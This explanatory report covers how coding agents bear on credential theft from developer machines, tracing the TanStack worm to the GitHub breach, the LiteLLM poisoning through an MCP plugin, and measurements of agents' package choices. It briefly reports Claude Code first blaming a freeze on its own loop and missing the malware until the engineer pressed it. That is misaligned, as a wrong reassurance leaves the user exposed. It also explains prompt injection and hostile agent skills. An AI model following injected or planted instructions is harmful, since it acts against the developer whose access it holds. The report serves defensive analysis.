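# Coding agents and the compromise of developer machines

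## What a developer's machine holds and what a coding agent can do on it

Programmers write most software on ordinary laptops and desktop computers. These developer machines also hold the credentials for storing, building and releasing the code and for running it in the cloud. The access those credentials give is often worth more to a thief than the files on the machine. Since 2025 attackers have run a series of campaigns to steal such credentials, mostly through software and tools that programmers already trusted. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

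Over the same period, coding agents came into everyday use. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, is an AI system that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to finish a programming task. It usually works on the programmer's own machine, with the programmer's access. Credential theft is older than coding agents, and what they add to it depends on how programmers fetch, build and publish software.

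### What is on the machine

Much of the value on a developer's machine is in its tokens. A token is a string that lets whoever holds it act as a given user or service, usually without a password. Programs connect to GitHub (the site where most open source code is hosted) or a cloud provider many times a day, and nobody wants to type a password each time, so the tokens are kept in files or in the memory of running programs. The table adds registry tokens to the inventory in *The Developer Workstation Is the New Attack Surface* by SecureFlag, a company that sells security training.

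| On the machine | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Source code | Unreleased work, often with more secrets inside it |
| GitHub token, or SSH key (a file that proves identity to a remote computer) | Private code repositories, and servers that accept the key |
| Registry token | New versions of the packages it covers |
| Cloud credentials | Servers and stored data |
| API keys and database passwords | Outside services and test databases |
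| VPN access | The company's internal network |

Many of the API keys and passwords sit in the project files themselves, because a programmer pasted them there to get something working. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), 32.2% of companies' internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones contain at least one secret. GitGuardian sells software that finds such secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the gap is plausible because people are less careful with code they think no outsider will see.

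The best count of the secrets that machines hold comes from data stolen by Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself, here by using stolen tokens to publish infected packages). In November 2025 its second wave posted the stolen data to public GitHub repositories, and GitGuardian analysed it. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* lists the credentials the malware looked for: npm, GitHub, the three big cloud providers and CircleCI, a build service. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 294,842 occurrences of secrets across 6,943 machines. There were 33,185 distinct secrets, each appearing about nine times on average. Some 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than a hundred. SC Media reports that 3,760 of the distinct secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

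GitGuardian overstates how well these numbers represent the typical developer workstation. By its own count, 59% of the machines were servers that build software automatically, and the malware had already run on all the machines. The numbers still show that a thief who reaches one machine can often expect to find several credentials.

A single GitHub token with broad rights gives access to every repository its owner can reach, which in a company may be most of them. In May 2026, attackers breached roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after one employee installed a poisoned editor extension, as SiliconANGLE reported in *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026). A popular open-source package may be maintained by one person with one laptop, and anyone who can publish as that person can put code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version.

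### An ordinary package install

A package is a published bundle of reusable code that programmers download from a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). For example, a programmer who wants to draw charts on a web page types one command with the name of a charting package. The package manager, the program that downloads packages, looks up which versions exist. Unless the project records the exact version to use, the package manager normally takes the newest one that fits, which may have been published only a few minutes earlier.

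The charting package needs other packages, which need others in turn. All of them are dependencies of the project. Those the programmer asked for are direct dependencies, and those installed because another package needs them are indirect. A request for one package may install a hundred, from maintainers whose names never appear on the screen.

Some packages include an install script, which is code that runs automatically while the package is being installed, before anyone has used it. These scripts have legitimate uses. Deno's *Run npm lifecycle scripts* explains that packages with parts written in a lower-level language need a build step to work. But an install script can contain any code. GitHub, which owns npm, warned in *New npm features for secure publishing and safe consumption* (2022) that installing a package just to inspect it was not guaranteed to be safe.

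For years npm ran the install scripts of direct and indirect dependencies by default. Version 12, released in July 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026), runs an install script only if the project explicitly allows it (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). This removes only part of the risk, because older versions of npm still run the scripts by default, and hostile code in a package can also run when the programmer starts the program or runs its tests.

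The code always runs with the user's own rights. Operating systems mainly separate one user from another and do much less to separate the programs that one user starts, so a script inside a charting package can usually read the programmer's SSH key and cloud credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for safer agent logins, treats a compromised dependency's install script as the standard case of hostile code running beside an agent with the same privileges.

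### From source code to published package

Larger projects release software through a build pipeline rather than from a laptop. The pipeline is an automated system that tests, builds and publishes the software, usually on rented servers that start up when someone changes the code. It needs permission to publish, and for a long time that meant giving it a copy of a maintainer's token.

An npm token with publishing rights acts as the user who made it. The user can limit it to certain packages, give it an end date, and set it to skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that npm otherwise asks for. That setting overrides even a package's own requirement for a second factor, according to npm's *About access tokens*, so anyone who steals such a token can publish at once. From January 2027, npm plans to require a maintainer to approve each version uploaded with a token, using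 a second factor, before the public can install it. GitHub has already cut the life of new npm tokens with write access to seven days by default and 90 at most (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). A short life helps if a token is forgotten in an old file, but does little against malware that uses the token within minutes.

Trusted publishing lets a maintainer publish without a stored token. The maintainer tells npm which pipeline may publish a package, and the build service issues each run of that pipeline a short-lived signed credential that identifies it. npm has offered this for all packages since July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). npm still accepts tokens after a project adopts this safer method, until the maintainer separately forbids them.

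Packages published this way usually carry provenance, a signed record of which build pipeline produced the package and from which version of the source code. npm creates the record automatically for public packages built from public repositories on GitHub's or GitLab's build service. The record ties a package to a pipeline rather than to a verified person, a deliberate choice in *Build provenance for all package registries*, from OpenSSF, an industry group for open source security. The record also does not show that the code is safe, because if an attacker gets a malicious change into the source, the pipeline will build it and sign an accurate record of the build.

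### How a coding agent works on the machine

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and describes each as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The agent works in a loop. The harness gathers the user's request, the project's instruction files (notes on how to work in that project) and relevant source files into one text. The model replies with a proposed action, such as reading another file, changing a line, fetching a web page or running a command. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model proposes the next step. If a test fails because a package is missing, the next step may well be to install it.

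An agent's permission mode determines which of its proposed actions it may take without asking a person. In Manual mode, Claude Code can read without asking but stops for approval before most edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) presented this as a safer alternative to skipping all checks on long tasks. At that time, Claude Code asked before every file change and command by default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto is now the usual starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise plans and direct API use start in Manual.

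The protection lost in that change depends on how well people judged the commands they were asked to approve. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to ask, before they approve a command, which files, accounts or hosts it touches, whether they can undo it and whether its output could include a credential. Those questions are hard to answer for a package install, because a command that names the charting package doesn't list the hundred other packages that come with it.

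A sandbox closes off parts of the file system or the network to limit what a running command can reach, which a permission mode does not do. The eleven agents differ widely in their sandboxing. Codex and Gemini CLI have their own sandboxes, and Claude Code offers one that the user has to turn on. OpenCode has none and by default allows nearly everything inside the project folder. Pi, a deliberately small agent, runs its built-in tools without asking and with the user's full permissions. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

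Without a sandbox, an agent has the same access as its user. Ganesan writes that this usually includes an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and an npm token. How closely a person supervises the agent varies separately from its access. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding tools into six levels, from completing a line to starting tasks unasked. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs packages while a person approves individual or risky steps. At level 4, the person sees only the finished result. The same product can work at either level, so you can learn little about the risk from its name.

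### Add-ons and prompt injection

Three kinds of add-on for editors and agents matter here. An editor extension is a program that runs inside the code editor, commonly with access to the open project and the user's other files. An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent reads when a task calls for it. An MCP server lets an agent use an outside tool, such as an issue tracker or a database, through the Model Context Protocol, introduced in November 2024. Of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, nine support skills and eight support MCP.

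Developers also install agent add-ons, such as connectors and skills, written by strangers. Connectors often need credentials of their own. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. An agent follows a skill's instructions by design, so an attacker who writes a hostile skill does not have to trick the agent into following it.

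Other text works only if it tricks the agent. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, written so that the system treats it as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the prompt, and indirect if the agent comes across it in a web page, a bug report, a code comment or a package description. The attack is possible because the loop described above combines the user's request and everything the agent has fetched into one text, with no enforced separation between instructions and information. Claude Code reduces the exposure for most web pages by having a separate model call read the page and return an answer, but the attacker's text can still influence that answer.

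The problem is harder in software projects than elsewhere. Jha and colleagues point out that legitimate documentation is full of instructions, including installation commands. A filter therefore cannot simply reject text that tells the reader to run something. It has to determine whether the instruction is appropriate for that text and that reader, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

### Where agents could change the risk

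Malware running on a developer's machine can usually read whatever the user can read, whether or not an agent is present. Agents matter to the extent that they change how often hostile code runs, how much it finds, or what happens to the credentials afterwards. Agents could make a difference in five places.

1. Installing packages. An agent can choose the name and the version and run the install itself, perhaps without anyone looking. Whether it chooses worse than a hurried programmer is a matter for measurement.
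2. Being called on by malware. An agent already on the machine is a capable search tool, and a hostile script that runs as the user may be able to start it.
3. Opening hostile projects. Programmers have always looked at strangers' code. An agent also takes in the project's instructions, and some of the project's settings can make software run.
4. Storing secrets. Agents need keys for their models and connectors, and many keep an agent trace, a record of what they read, wrote and ran in a session, in which a password may turn up.
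5. Using tokens. An agent that publishes a package or deletes a server does so under the developer's name, and the service on the other end generally cannot tell which of the two acted.

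## From one package install to the GitHub breach of May 2026

In May 2026 a package install on one programmer's machine led, within seven days, to the theft of about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub. It is the best-documented attack chain of its kind, because most of the organisations involved have published accounts, some with times to the second. A coding agent was not necessary to the attack in any published account, so the case is a baseline for how far attackers can get with ordinary installs and automatic updates.

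### How TanStack's own pipeline published the malware

TanStack is a collection of open source tools for building web applications. The project released its packages through trusted publishing, and the attacker targeted the pipeline rather than a maintainer's token.

TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the sequence of events. On the morning of 11 May, an outsider proposed a change to the code, as anyone can in an open source project. Part of the project's automation ran the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it. The attacker removed the changes and closed the proposal within 45 minutes, but the run had left altered files for the release pipeline to pick up. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged two ordinary fixes. Each merge started the release pipeline, where the attacker's code ran and took the short-lived publishing credential. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, that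 code published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each.

TanStack found that the attacker had combined three publicly known weaknesses and copied one script from a March 2025 attack, leaving the original author's credit in place.

The malicious versions carried valid provenance because TanStack's real pipeline had produced them. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, adds that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow. Someone who checked the provenance or read the project's main source code would have found nothing wrong.

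On each machine that installed one of these versions, the malware searched for cloud, GitHub, npm and SSH credentials. It sent them out over an encrypted messaging network, so there was no attacker's server to shut down. It was also a worm that looked up which other packages the victim maintained and tried to publish infected versions of them. According to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), the security company Socket places the attack in a campaign its operators call Mini Shai-Hulud, active since 29 April, and suspects a group named TeamPCP.

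Outside researchers caught the attack quickly. TanStack says this took about 20 minutes, although its timeline puts the first public report at around 19:50, about 24 minutes after the last upload. The project had no alert of its own, and its maintainers think they were lucky that the attacker's code broke the project's tests, which made the attack easy to notice. They write that a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours.

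Removing the malware took longer than detecting it. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and this rule applied to nearly all of the 84 malicious versions. TanStack could only deprecate them, which attaches a warning, and ask npm to delete the files. The maintainers emailed npm at about 20:30 and began deprecating the versions at about 21:00. Anyone could still install the malware until npm deleted the files, and two days later TanStack did not know how many people had installed it.

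### Fifty seconds on a contributor's machine

One of them was a contributor to Nx, a toolkit for managing large codebases. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) reconstructs what followed, with help from the contributor's forensic work. At 20:43:01 UTC on 11 May, the contributor installed the packages for a project outside Nx's GitHub organisation. pnpm, an alternative to the npm package manager, selected a TanStack version that was 77 minutes old. By then, the public report of the attack was almost an hour old.

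The attacker first changed Nx's repositories with the contributor's GitHub token 50 seconds later, at 20:43:51, though Hsu elsewhere gives the gap as 74 seconds. Either gap is so short that the malware was almost certainly using the token automatically, with no person choosing the target.

That first change added an automated job to collect the whole organisation's secrets, named to look like the work of a trusted bot. Less than half a minute later, the attacker began deleting the records of automated runs in several repositories. The install and the malware ran again on the contributor's machine at 21:34 and 21:36, and a second round of deletions followed.

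Nx learned of the TanStack attack when the advisory came out that night. It checked its internal repositories, found them clean and concluded it had not been affected. The bad install had happened in someone else's project, so checking Nx's own repositories could not have found it.

Someone used the same token again late on 15 May, but with different software. Hsu suggests that the token may have been sold, the attackers may have changed their automation, or a second person may have taken over. The last recorded use came eight minutes later, shortly after midnight on 16 May. Hsu puts the whole period at about 5 days and 4 hours, but the timestamps in the same account give about 4 days and 3 hours. Hsu also describes the attacker as active in Nx's repositories for seven days, but the logged activity lasted a little under an hour on the first evening and eight minutes four days later.

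Those traces were in GitHub's audit log the whole time, but nobody at Nx was watching it. Hsu notes that sending the log to a monitoring system takes enterprise-level equipment that most teams don't run.

### A poisoned editor extension

Nx Console is an extension that lets programmers run Nx from inside their code editor. At 12:30 UTC on 18 May, the attacker used the contributor's identity to upload a malicious version to the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's store for extensions to the VS Code editor. This step is less certain than the others because Hsu does not identify the credential used, and the last logged use of the stolen GitHub token was two days earlier.

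Automated checks at Microsoft did not stop the upload. Nor did a three-minute scan at Open VSX, a second store that serves compatible editors.

The extension looked and worked as usual. When it started, it fetched a hidden package from a commit that the attacker had planted in Nx's official repository, according to Nir Zadok of OX Security, quoted by The Hacker News. The package stole much the same credentials as the TanStack malware. It also stole Claude Code's configuration and, if the user had unlocked the 1Password password manager, its contents.

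Microsoft's Marketplace emails publishers about every upload. At 12:36, a maintainer who was not expecting a release received one of these emails, which prompted them to withdraw the malicious version at 12:47. The Marketplace recorded the withdrawal a minute later. Open VSX does not send such emails. The maintainer thought of Open VSX only afterwards, and the malicious version stayed there until 13:09.

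That makes about 18 minutes on one store and 36 on the other. Hsu's summary gives 11 minutes for the Marketplace, but that is the time from the email to the withdrawal. OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026), the public vulnerability record, gives the right durations but dates the upload to 19 May. That date is probably a mistake, since Nx's detailed timeline gives 18 May.

It is much less clear how many machines ran the malicious version. Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses, but Nx's telemetry recorded about 6,000 activations, meaning times the malicious version started up in an editor.

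The three figures measure different things. One programmer may start the extension several times, so the 6,000 activations may have come from fewer than 6,000 machines. But 28 is hard to believe as a total for an extension with 2.2 million installs (Infosecurity Magazine, *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*, 2026). Editors update extensions automatically by default, and Hsu thinks Microsoft's count may leave updates out. If so, the 28 were only the people who installed Nx Console for the first time in those 18 minutes. Nx advised everyone who had automatic updates on during the window to assume their machine was compromised.

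### The theft from GitHub

A GitHub employee had the malicious extension. Wales (2026), GitHub's head of information security, wrote in *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories* that the company had detected and contained the compromise of the employee's device on Monday 18 May. The familiar figure of about 3,800 stolen repositories came from the attackers. Wales called it "directionally consistent" with the investigation so far, so GitHub has confirmed it only roughly.

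The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) says GitHub detected the breach on 18 May. Some accounts, including a personal blog by Voss, say 19 May, probably because GitHub posted a thread on X at 04:04 UTC on 20 May saying it had detected the compromise "yesterday". It was still the evening of 19 May at GitHub's headquarters in San Francisco, so "yesterday" meant the 18th. Going by that date, GitHub noticed the theft within hours of the extension's release, whereas Nx took a week to notice the misuse of its contributor's token.

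By then the attackers had already taken the code. Wales found no sign that they had reached customers' own repositories, but some of the internal ones contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. GitHub replaced its most important secrets that Monday and overnight. Wales (2026) later announced on GitHub's Japanese blog, in *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション*, that the company was also replacing the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that customers run on their own machines. Those customers had to install a new public key before they could apply future updates.

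Wales has not explained publicly how the attackers got from one device to thousands of repositories. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*, which draws on public statements and press reports, says the extension collected secrets and access tokens from the device. A single token with broad rights could have been enough. TeamPCP claimed the theft and offered the data to a single buyer for at least $50,000. It then apparently joined with another group, Lapsus$, to ask for $95,000.

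### OpenAI's two devices

The TanStack malware reached other companies directly, without going through Nx. The Hacker News lists OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs among those affected. Another case became public in September. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), the security company CrowdSec traced the copying of about 170 of its private repositories to a token linked to the TanStack attack, and the token worked through a former employee's account.

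Two days after the attack, OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), which disclosed that the malware had compromised two employees' devices. The attackers then got into a limited number of the internal source code repositories those employees could reach and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". Working with an outside forensics firm, OpenAI found no access to customer data, no changes to its software and no later use of the stolen credentials.

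The repositories also held the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone with one may be able to pass off a fake ChatGPT or Codex application as genuine. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had tried, but it replaced the certificates and told everyone with its Mac applications to update by 12 June.

OpenAI did not cancel the old Mac certificate immediately, because that could have blocked people from downloading legitimate copies or opening them for the first time. Meanwhile, it arranged for new software signed with the old certificate to fail Apple's notarisation check, so that Macs would block a fake by default. Responding to the two bad installs took OpenAI a month of work and required every user of its Mac applications to update.

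OpenAI had already begun to introduce new defenses after a similar attack on the axios package. These were release-age rules, which refuse package versions newer than a set age, and software that checks provenance. The phased rollout had not yet reached the two devices. OpenAI believes the new settings would have prevented the download. The release-age rule would have had to block the malicious packages, because they had valid provenance.

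### Four links that could have broken

Hsu traces the compromise of Nx Console to four failures in a row and argues that removing any one of them would have prevented it.

1. TanStack's pipeline let an attacker publish under the project's name.
2. The project where the contributor ran the install had a seven-day release-age rule, but the rule had no effect. pnpm supports it only from version 10.16, and the project's settings required version 10.14, which ignored the rule without any warning.
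3. Any program running as the contributor could get hold of the GitHub token. Nx had a practice of keeping such tokens in a password manager that releases them only when needed, but nobody checked whether contributors followed it. This one had not.
4. Any core contributor could release a new version of Nx Console alone. Nx required a second person's approval for some of its other software and had not extended this to the extension.

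The claim is most convincing for the release-age rule. If the rule had worked, pnpm would have refused the package and the malware would never have reached the machine. Hsu slightly overstates the case in writing that any rule above zero would have been enough, since a one-hour rule would have let through a 77-minute-old package. Hsu also calls delay the only defence available to people who install packages, but the TanStack advisory recommends another, temporarily turning off install scripts.

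The password manager is a less reliable safeguard. The TanStack malware also looked for SSH keys and npm tokens, either of which might have given the attacker another way in. The malware in Nx Console a week later could steal the contents of 1Password itself if the user had left it unlocked. Better storage would have removed the easiest route to the GitHub token, but it might not have stopped the attack.

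A second approver would probably have protected GitHub and the extension's other users, because nobody at Nx was expecting a release that day. That check would have come too late to protect Nx's own repositories, which the attacker had entered a week earlier.

Nx has since begun requiring a second person's approval for the extension and monitoring its audit log. TanStack allowed only core maintainers to make some changes to its automation, and debated whether outsiders should still be able to propose code. The worry, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*, is that many maintainers start out as strangers who propose a small fix.

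### Who or what started the installs

The victims have published little about what set off each of these events, so it is unclear whether an agent was involved at any point.

| Where the malware ran | What the victim has published about the start |
|---|---|
| TanStack's release pipeline | A maintainer merged two ordinary fixes |
| Nx contributor's machine | The contributor ran a routine install; "the developer's session" later repeated it |
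| Two OpenAI devices | The devices downloaded the package; nothing on who or what asked for it |
| GitHub employee's device | The device had a poisoned extension; nothing on how it got there |

Hsu's wording suggests that a person typed the command on the contributor's machine, but programmers also describe work this way when an agent ran the command for them. The two repeats within the hour are even more ambiguous. A "session" that reruns an install could be a person retrying after an error, a script, or an agent working through a task. Hsu mentions no agent, and the simplest reading is that there was none.

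OpenAI does not say whether a coding agent ran these two installs or employees ran them by hand. Its programmers presumably make heavy use of the company's own coding agent, but they still install some packages by hand, so their use of the agent is not evidence about these installs.

The malware may have reached GitHub without any person or agent deciding to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker group hits 3,800 internal GitHub repositories via poisoned developer plugin* reports that the employee installed the extension, but Wales wrote only that the compromise involved one. If the employee already used Nx Console, the editor could have downloaded the new version automatically. Raphael Silva of the security company Aikido, also quoted by The Hacker News, points out that extension stores impose no waiting period before a newly released update reaches users' machines.

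AI tools played a minor part in this chain. The attacker made the malicious commit at TanStack under the name "claude", with an invented email address, and TanStack states that this was unrelated to Anthropic's real Claude. The poisoned extension disguised its download as a routine MCP set-up task, evidently because the attackers expected programmers not to question one, but the download would have worked under any other label. The attackers also stole Claude Code configurations, which they didn't need for the next step. Elsewhere in the same campaign, attackers used agents' settings to run their code, but no step in the accounts of this chain depended on that.

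Suppose an agent ran the contributor's install. It would have used the same outdated pnpm, which would have ignored the same rule and fetched the same package. Without a sandbox, the malware would have found the same token. An agent in a well-configured sandbox might have been safer than a person at an ordinary command line, because the sandbox might have kept the malware from reading the token or sending it anywhere.

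The bigger difference would be in how many machines are exposed. This attack worked because one contributor happened to install packages during the few hours when the malicious versions were available. If agents install packages more often than people do, or adopt new versions sooner, more machines will be exposed in a similar attack.

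## Agents that choose and install packages

Coding agents could cause more bad installs by choosing worse packages than people do or by installing packages more often. Researchers have tested agents' choices in some detail, but they know much less about how often agents install packages and very little about how programmers would do on the same tasks.

### How an agent comes to install something

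Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a chart to a web page, and the project has no charting package. The agent may use a package name its model learned in training, because popular packages appear many times in the training data. It may find a name in the project's documentation and run the install command printed there. Or it may run the program, get an error about a missing package and install the package named in the error.

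If the agent's install command gives only a package's name, the package manager chooses the version, normally the newest. If the agent edits the project's list of dependencies directly, it usually writes a version number too, which may also come from memory. In the more permissive modes, no person sees the install command before it runs.

In *package security problems for ai agents*, Nesbitt (2026) argues that agents run installs with broader permissions and less scrutiny than a developer at a terminal. The claim about permissions is doubtful, since an agent without a sandbox normally has the same access as its user. It is more plausible that agents' installs get less scrutiny, though that depends on how closely the developer would have checked them.

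Some installs involve no choice by a model. Many connectors for agents are packages, and an editor may download them and their dependencies whenever it starts them.

### How often agents install packages

Bloom Security, a company that blocks risky installs for its customers, has published figures from a study of millions of agents across dozens of organisations, which Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. Each agent installed 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day, depending on its type. The average endpoint (a computer on a company's network) ran three agents and received about 70 agent-installed packages a month. Developer machines ran five or more agents and received nearly 350 a month. These counts exclude the further dependencies each package brings in.

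The figures for an average endpoint are consistent. Three agents at 0.3 to 1.2 installs a day make 27 to 108 a month, and 70 is near the middle of that range. The figures for developer machines are harder to reconcile. Adebayo also gives these machines two to three direct installs a day, but doesn't say whether that is per machine or per agent.

| Assumption for a developer machine with five agents | Installs in 30 days |
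|---|---|
| Each agent installs 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day | 45 to 180 |
| The whole machine gets 2 to 3 a day | 60 to 90 |
| Each agent installs 2 to 3 a day | 300 to 450 |

Only the last assumption gives 350 a month, but it puts each agent on a developer machine at about twice the top of Bloom's range for individual agents. That could still be right if the range averages each type of agent across programmers and non-programmers. If two to three a day is the total for the machine, 350 a month is four to six times too high.

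Bloom's figures imply that agents make from two to about twelve package installs a day on a developer machine. Even that range is uncertain, because Bloom sells protection against these installs and the article ran in The Next Web's section for contributed pieces. There is no matching count of the packages that programmers installed by hand on the same machines.

Bloom's research also covered a flaw in npm's trusted publishing, which it named SlugFest. npm identified a package's authorised repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. This left some packages open to attackers who had stolen no credentials. Bloom found more than 1,500 such packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

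Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of these packages. This is weak evidence of danger from agents, because the package could have been taken over but Adebayo does not report that anyone had done so.

### LiteLLM and an install that no model chose

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI using a token exposed by an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to the attackers.

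An engineer at FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its product, discovered the malware and reported it to PyPI. According to the company's first disclosure, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), an agent add-on (an MCP plugin running inside the AI code editor Cursor) pulled in the malicious version as an indirect dependency.

The engineer later published the whole investigation in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*. The attackers uploaded the poisoned version at 10:52 UTC. At 10:58 Cursor reconnected to the plugin, and the tool that runs such plugins installed 77 packages, including the LiteLLM version uploaded six minutes earlier. Neither the engineer nor a language model had asked for it. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the plugin, which was mostly unused by then, accepted any version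 of LiteLLM. The engineer's main project restricted the version and stayed on a safe one.

The engineer noticed the malware only because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine was running 11,000 processes and froze. After a forced restart, the engineer asked Claude Code what had happened. Claude Code first attributed the freeze to a runaway loop of its own and found no sign of malware. The engineer did not believe this and kept asking, and Claude Code found the malicious package about half an hour after the restart. During the clean-up, the engineer opened Cursor again, which set off the malware a second time.

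PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes and downloads at more than 119,000. FutureSearch reports 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, but its own engineer found the bad version still available 66 minutes after upload, so PyPI's longer period is more credible.

PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs in that period were unpinned, meaning they weren't held to a known version and fetched the latest. That estimate covers installs by people, agents and build pipelines. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and most of them must come from programs. Automated systems therefore commonly fetched the latest version, as the plugin in Cursor did.

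### How frequency affects exposure

A simple formula shows how much the number of installs matters. Suppose a machine fetches the newest version of a certain package r times a day on average, at random and independent times, and a bad version is live for w days. The expected number of fetches in that period is rw, and the chance of no fetch at all is exp(−rw). The chance of getting the bad version at least once is therefore

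1 − exp(−rw).

Suppose, for illustration, that a bad version is live for four hours, or one sixth of a day. PyPI reports a similar time, 3 hours and 42 minutes, for telnyx, a second package that attackers compromised after the Trivy incident. A machine that fetches the package once every five days (r = 0.2) has about a 3% chance of getting the bad version, and one that fetches it once a day (r = 1) has about a 15% chance.

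Bloom counted installs of all packages, but r refers to one package, so the counts must be converted before they are used in the formula. r is the machine's daily installs multiplied by the share of them that bring in the newest version of that package, directly or as a dependency. If that share is one in twelve, 2.5 installs a day give an r of about 0.2, and 350 a month give an r of about 1. The two readings of Bloom's figure for developer machines therefore give exposures that differ almost fivefold.

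The risk also grows with repeated attacks. If ten such incidents happen in a year, each in a package the machine fetches at these rates, the chance of at least one bad install is 28% for the slower machine and 81% for the faster one.

Installs come in bursts while someone is working. Ten installs within an hour expose a machine less than ten spread across the day, so the formula overestimates exposure to most attacks, though it underestimates exposure to an attack launched when everyone is at work. More importantly, r counts only fetches of the newest version. Recording exact versions, or having a working release-age rule with a minimum age longer than the attack, can keep exposure close to zero however busy the agent is.

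### Old versions on some registries, the newest on others

An agent that takes version numbers from memory will tend to install old versions. These may have known vulnerabilities, but they are unlikely to be newly uploaded malware. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) measured how often agents do this. They wrote 60 short programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems. One was to create a new Python project for heavy matrix calculations. No task mentioned a package, so the agent had to decide whether it needed one.

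Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, tried each task three times, and so did OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sharma and colleagues called a version stale if the agent's own entry did not lead to the latest release. Opus chose a stale version in 29% of its runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39% of its own.

| Package system | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
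|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (steps for build pipelines) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

GitHub Actions account for most of the stale versions. Without them, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions have no install command, so both agents wrote a version from memory every time. On npm and PyPI, the agents mostly used commands that look up the latest release. For Java packages, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14, which probably explains most of the gap between the two agents.

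The two rows of zeros matter most for credential theft, because the attacks on TanStack and LiteLLM used npm and PyPI, and on those registries nothing the agents wrote kept them from installing the latest release. Sharma and colleagues treat this as the right outcome, and their tool stops agents from declaring anything older. For ordinary installs, PyPI instead recommends waiting perhaps three days after a release so that researchers have time to find malware. It also recommends scanning for vulnerabilities so that urgent security fixes don't have to wait. An agent that always tries to install the latest release will need a similar exception, or it will keep running into the delay.

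In the same experiment, Opus declared no package and wrote the feature itself in 34 of its 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 npm runs. This counts in the agents' favour, because an agent that can write a small function in seconds has less need for a stranger's package, and leaving out a package also keeps its dependencies out of the project.

### Invented package names

Early research on models' choices focused on packages that don't exist. A model can produce a plausible package name that nobody has published. An attacker can then register that name, a practice known as slopsquatting, and the next person or agent who installs the package gets the attacker's code.

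The best-known figures on invented packages come from a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. According to *npm Package Security*, by the security vendor Xygeni, the study tested 16 models and found that nearly one in five recommended packages did not exist, and that the models had invented over 200,000 different package names. Xygeni still uses these figures to explain the danger of current agents, although the study tested models from 2024.

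*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the test with five frontier models from 2026 and 199,840 samples of generated Python and JavaScript code, checking each package name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. Commercial models had already reached that level in 2024, and open-weight models, which had been worse, have since caught up.

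All five models invented 104 of the same package names, and a name that every model produces is more useful to an attacker. An earlier version of the study listed 127 such names, but it had mistaken 26 correct names for inventions. Those 26 were names used in code for packages that have a different name in the registry.

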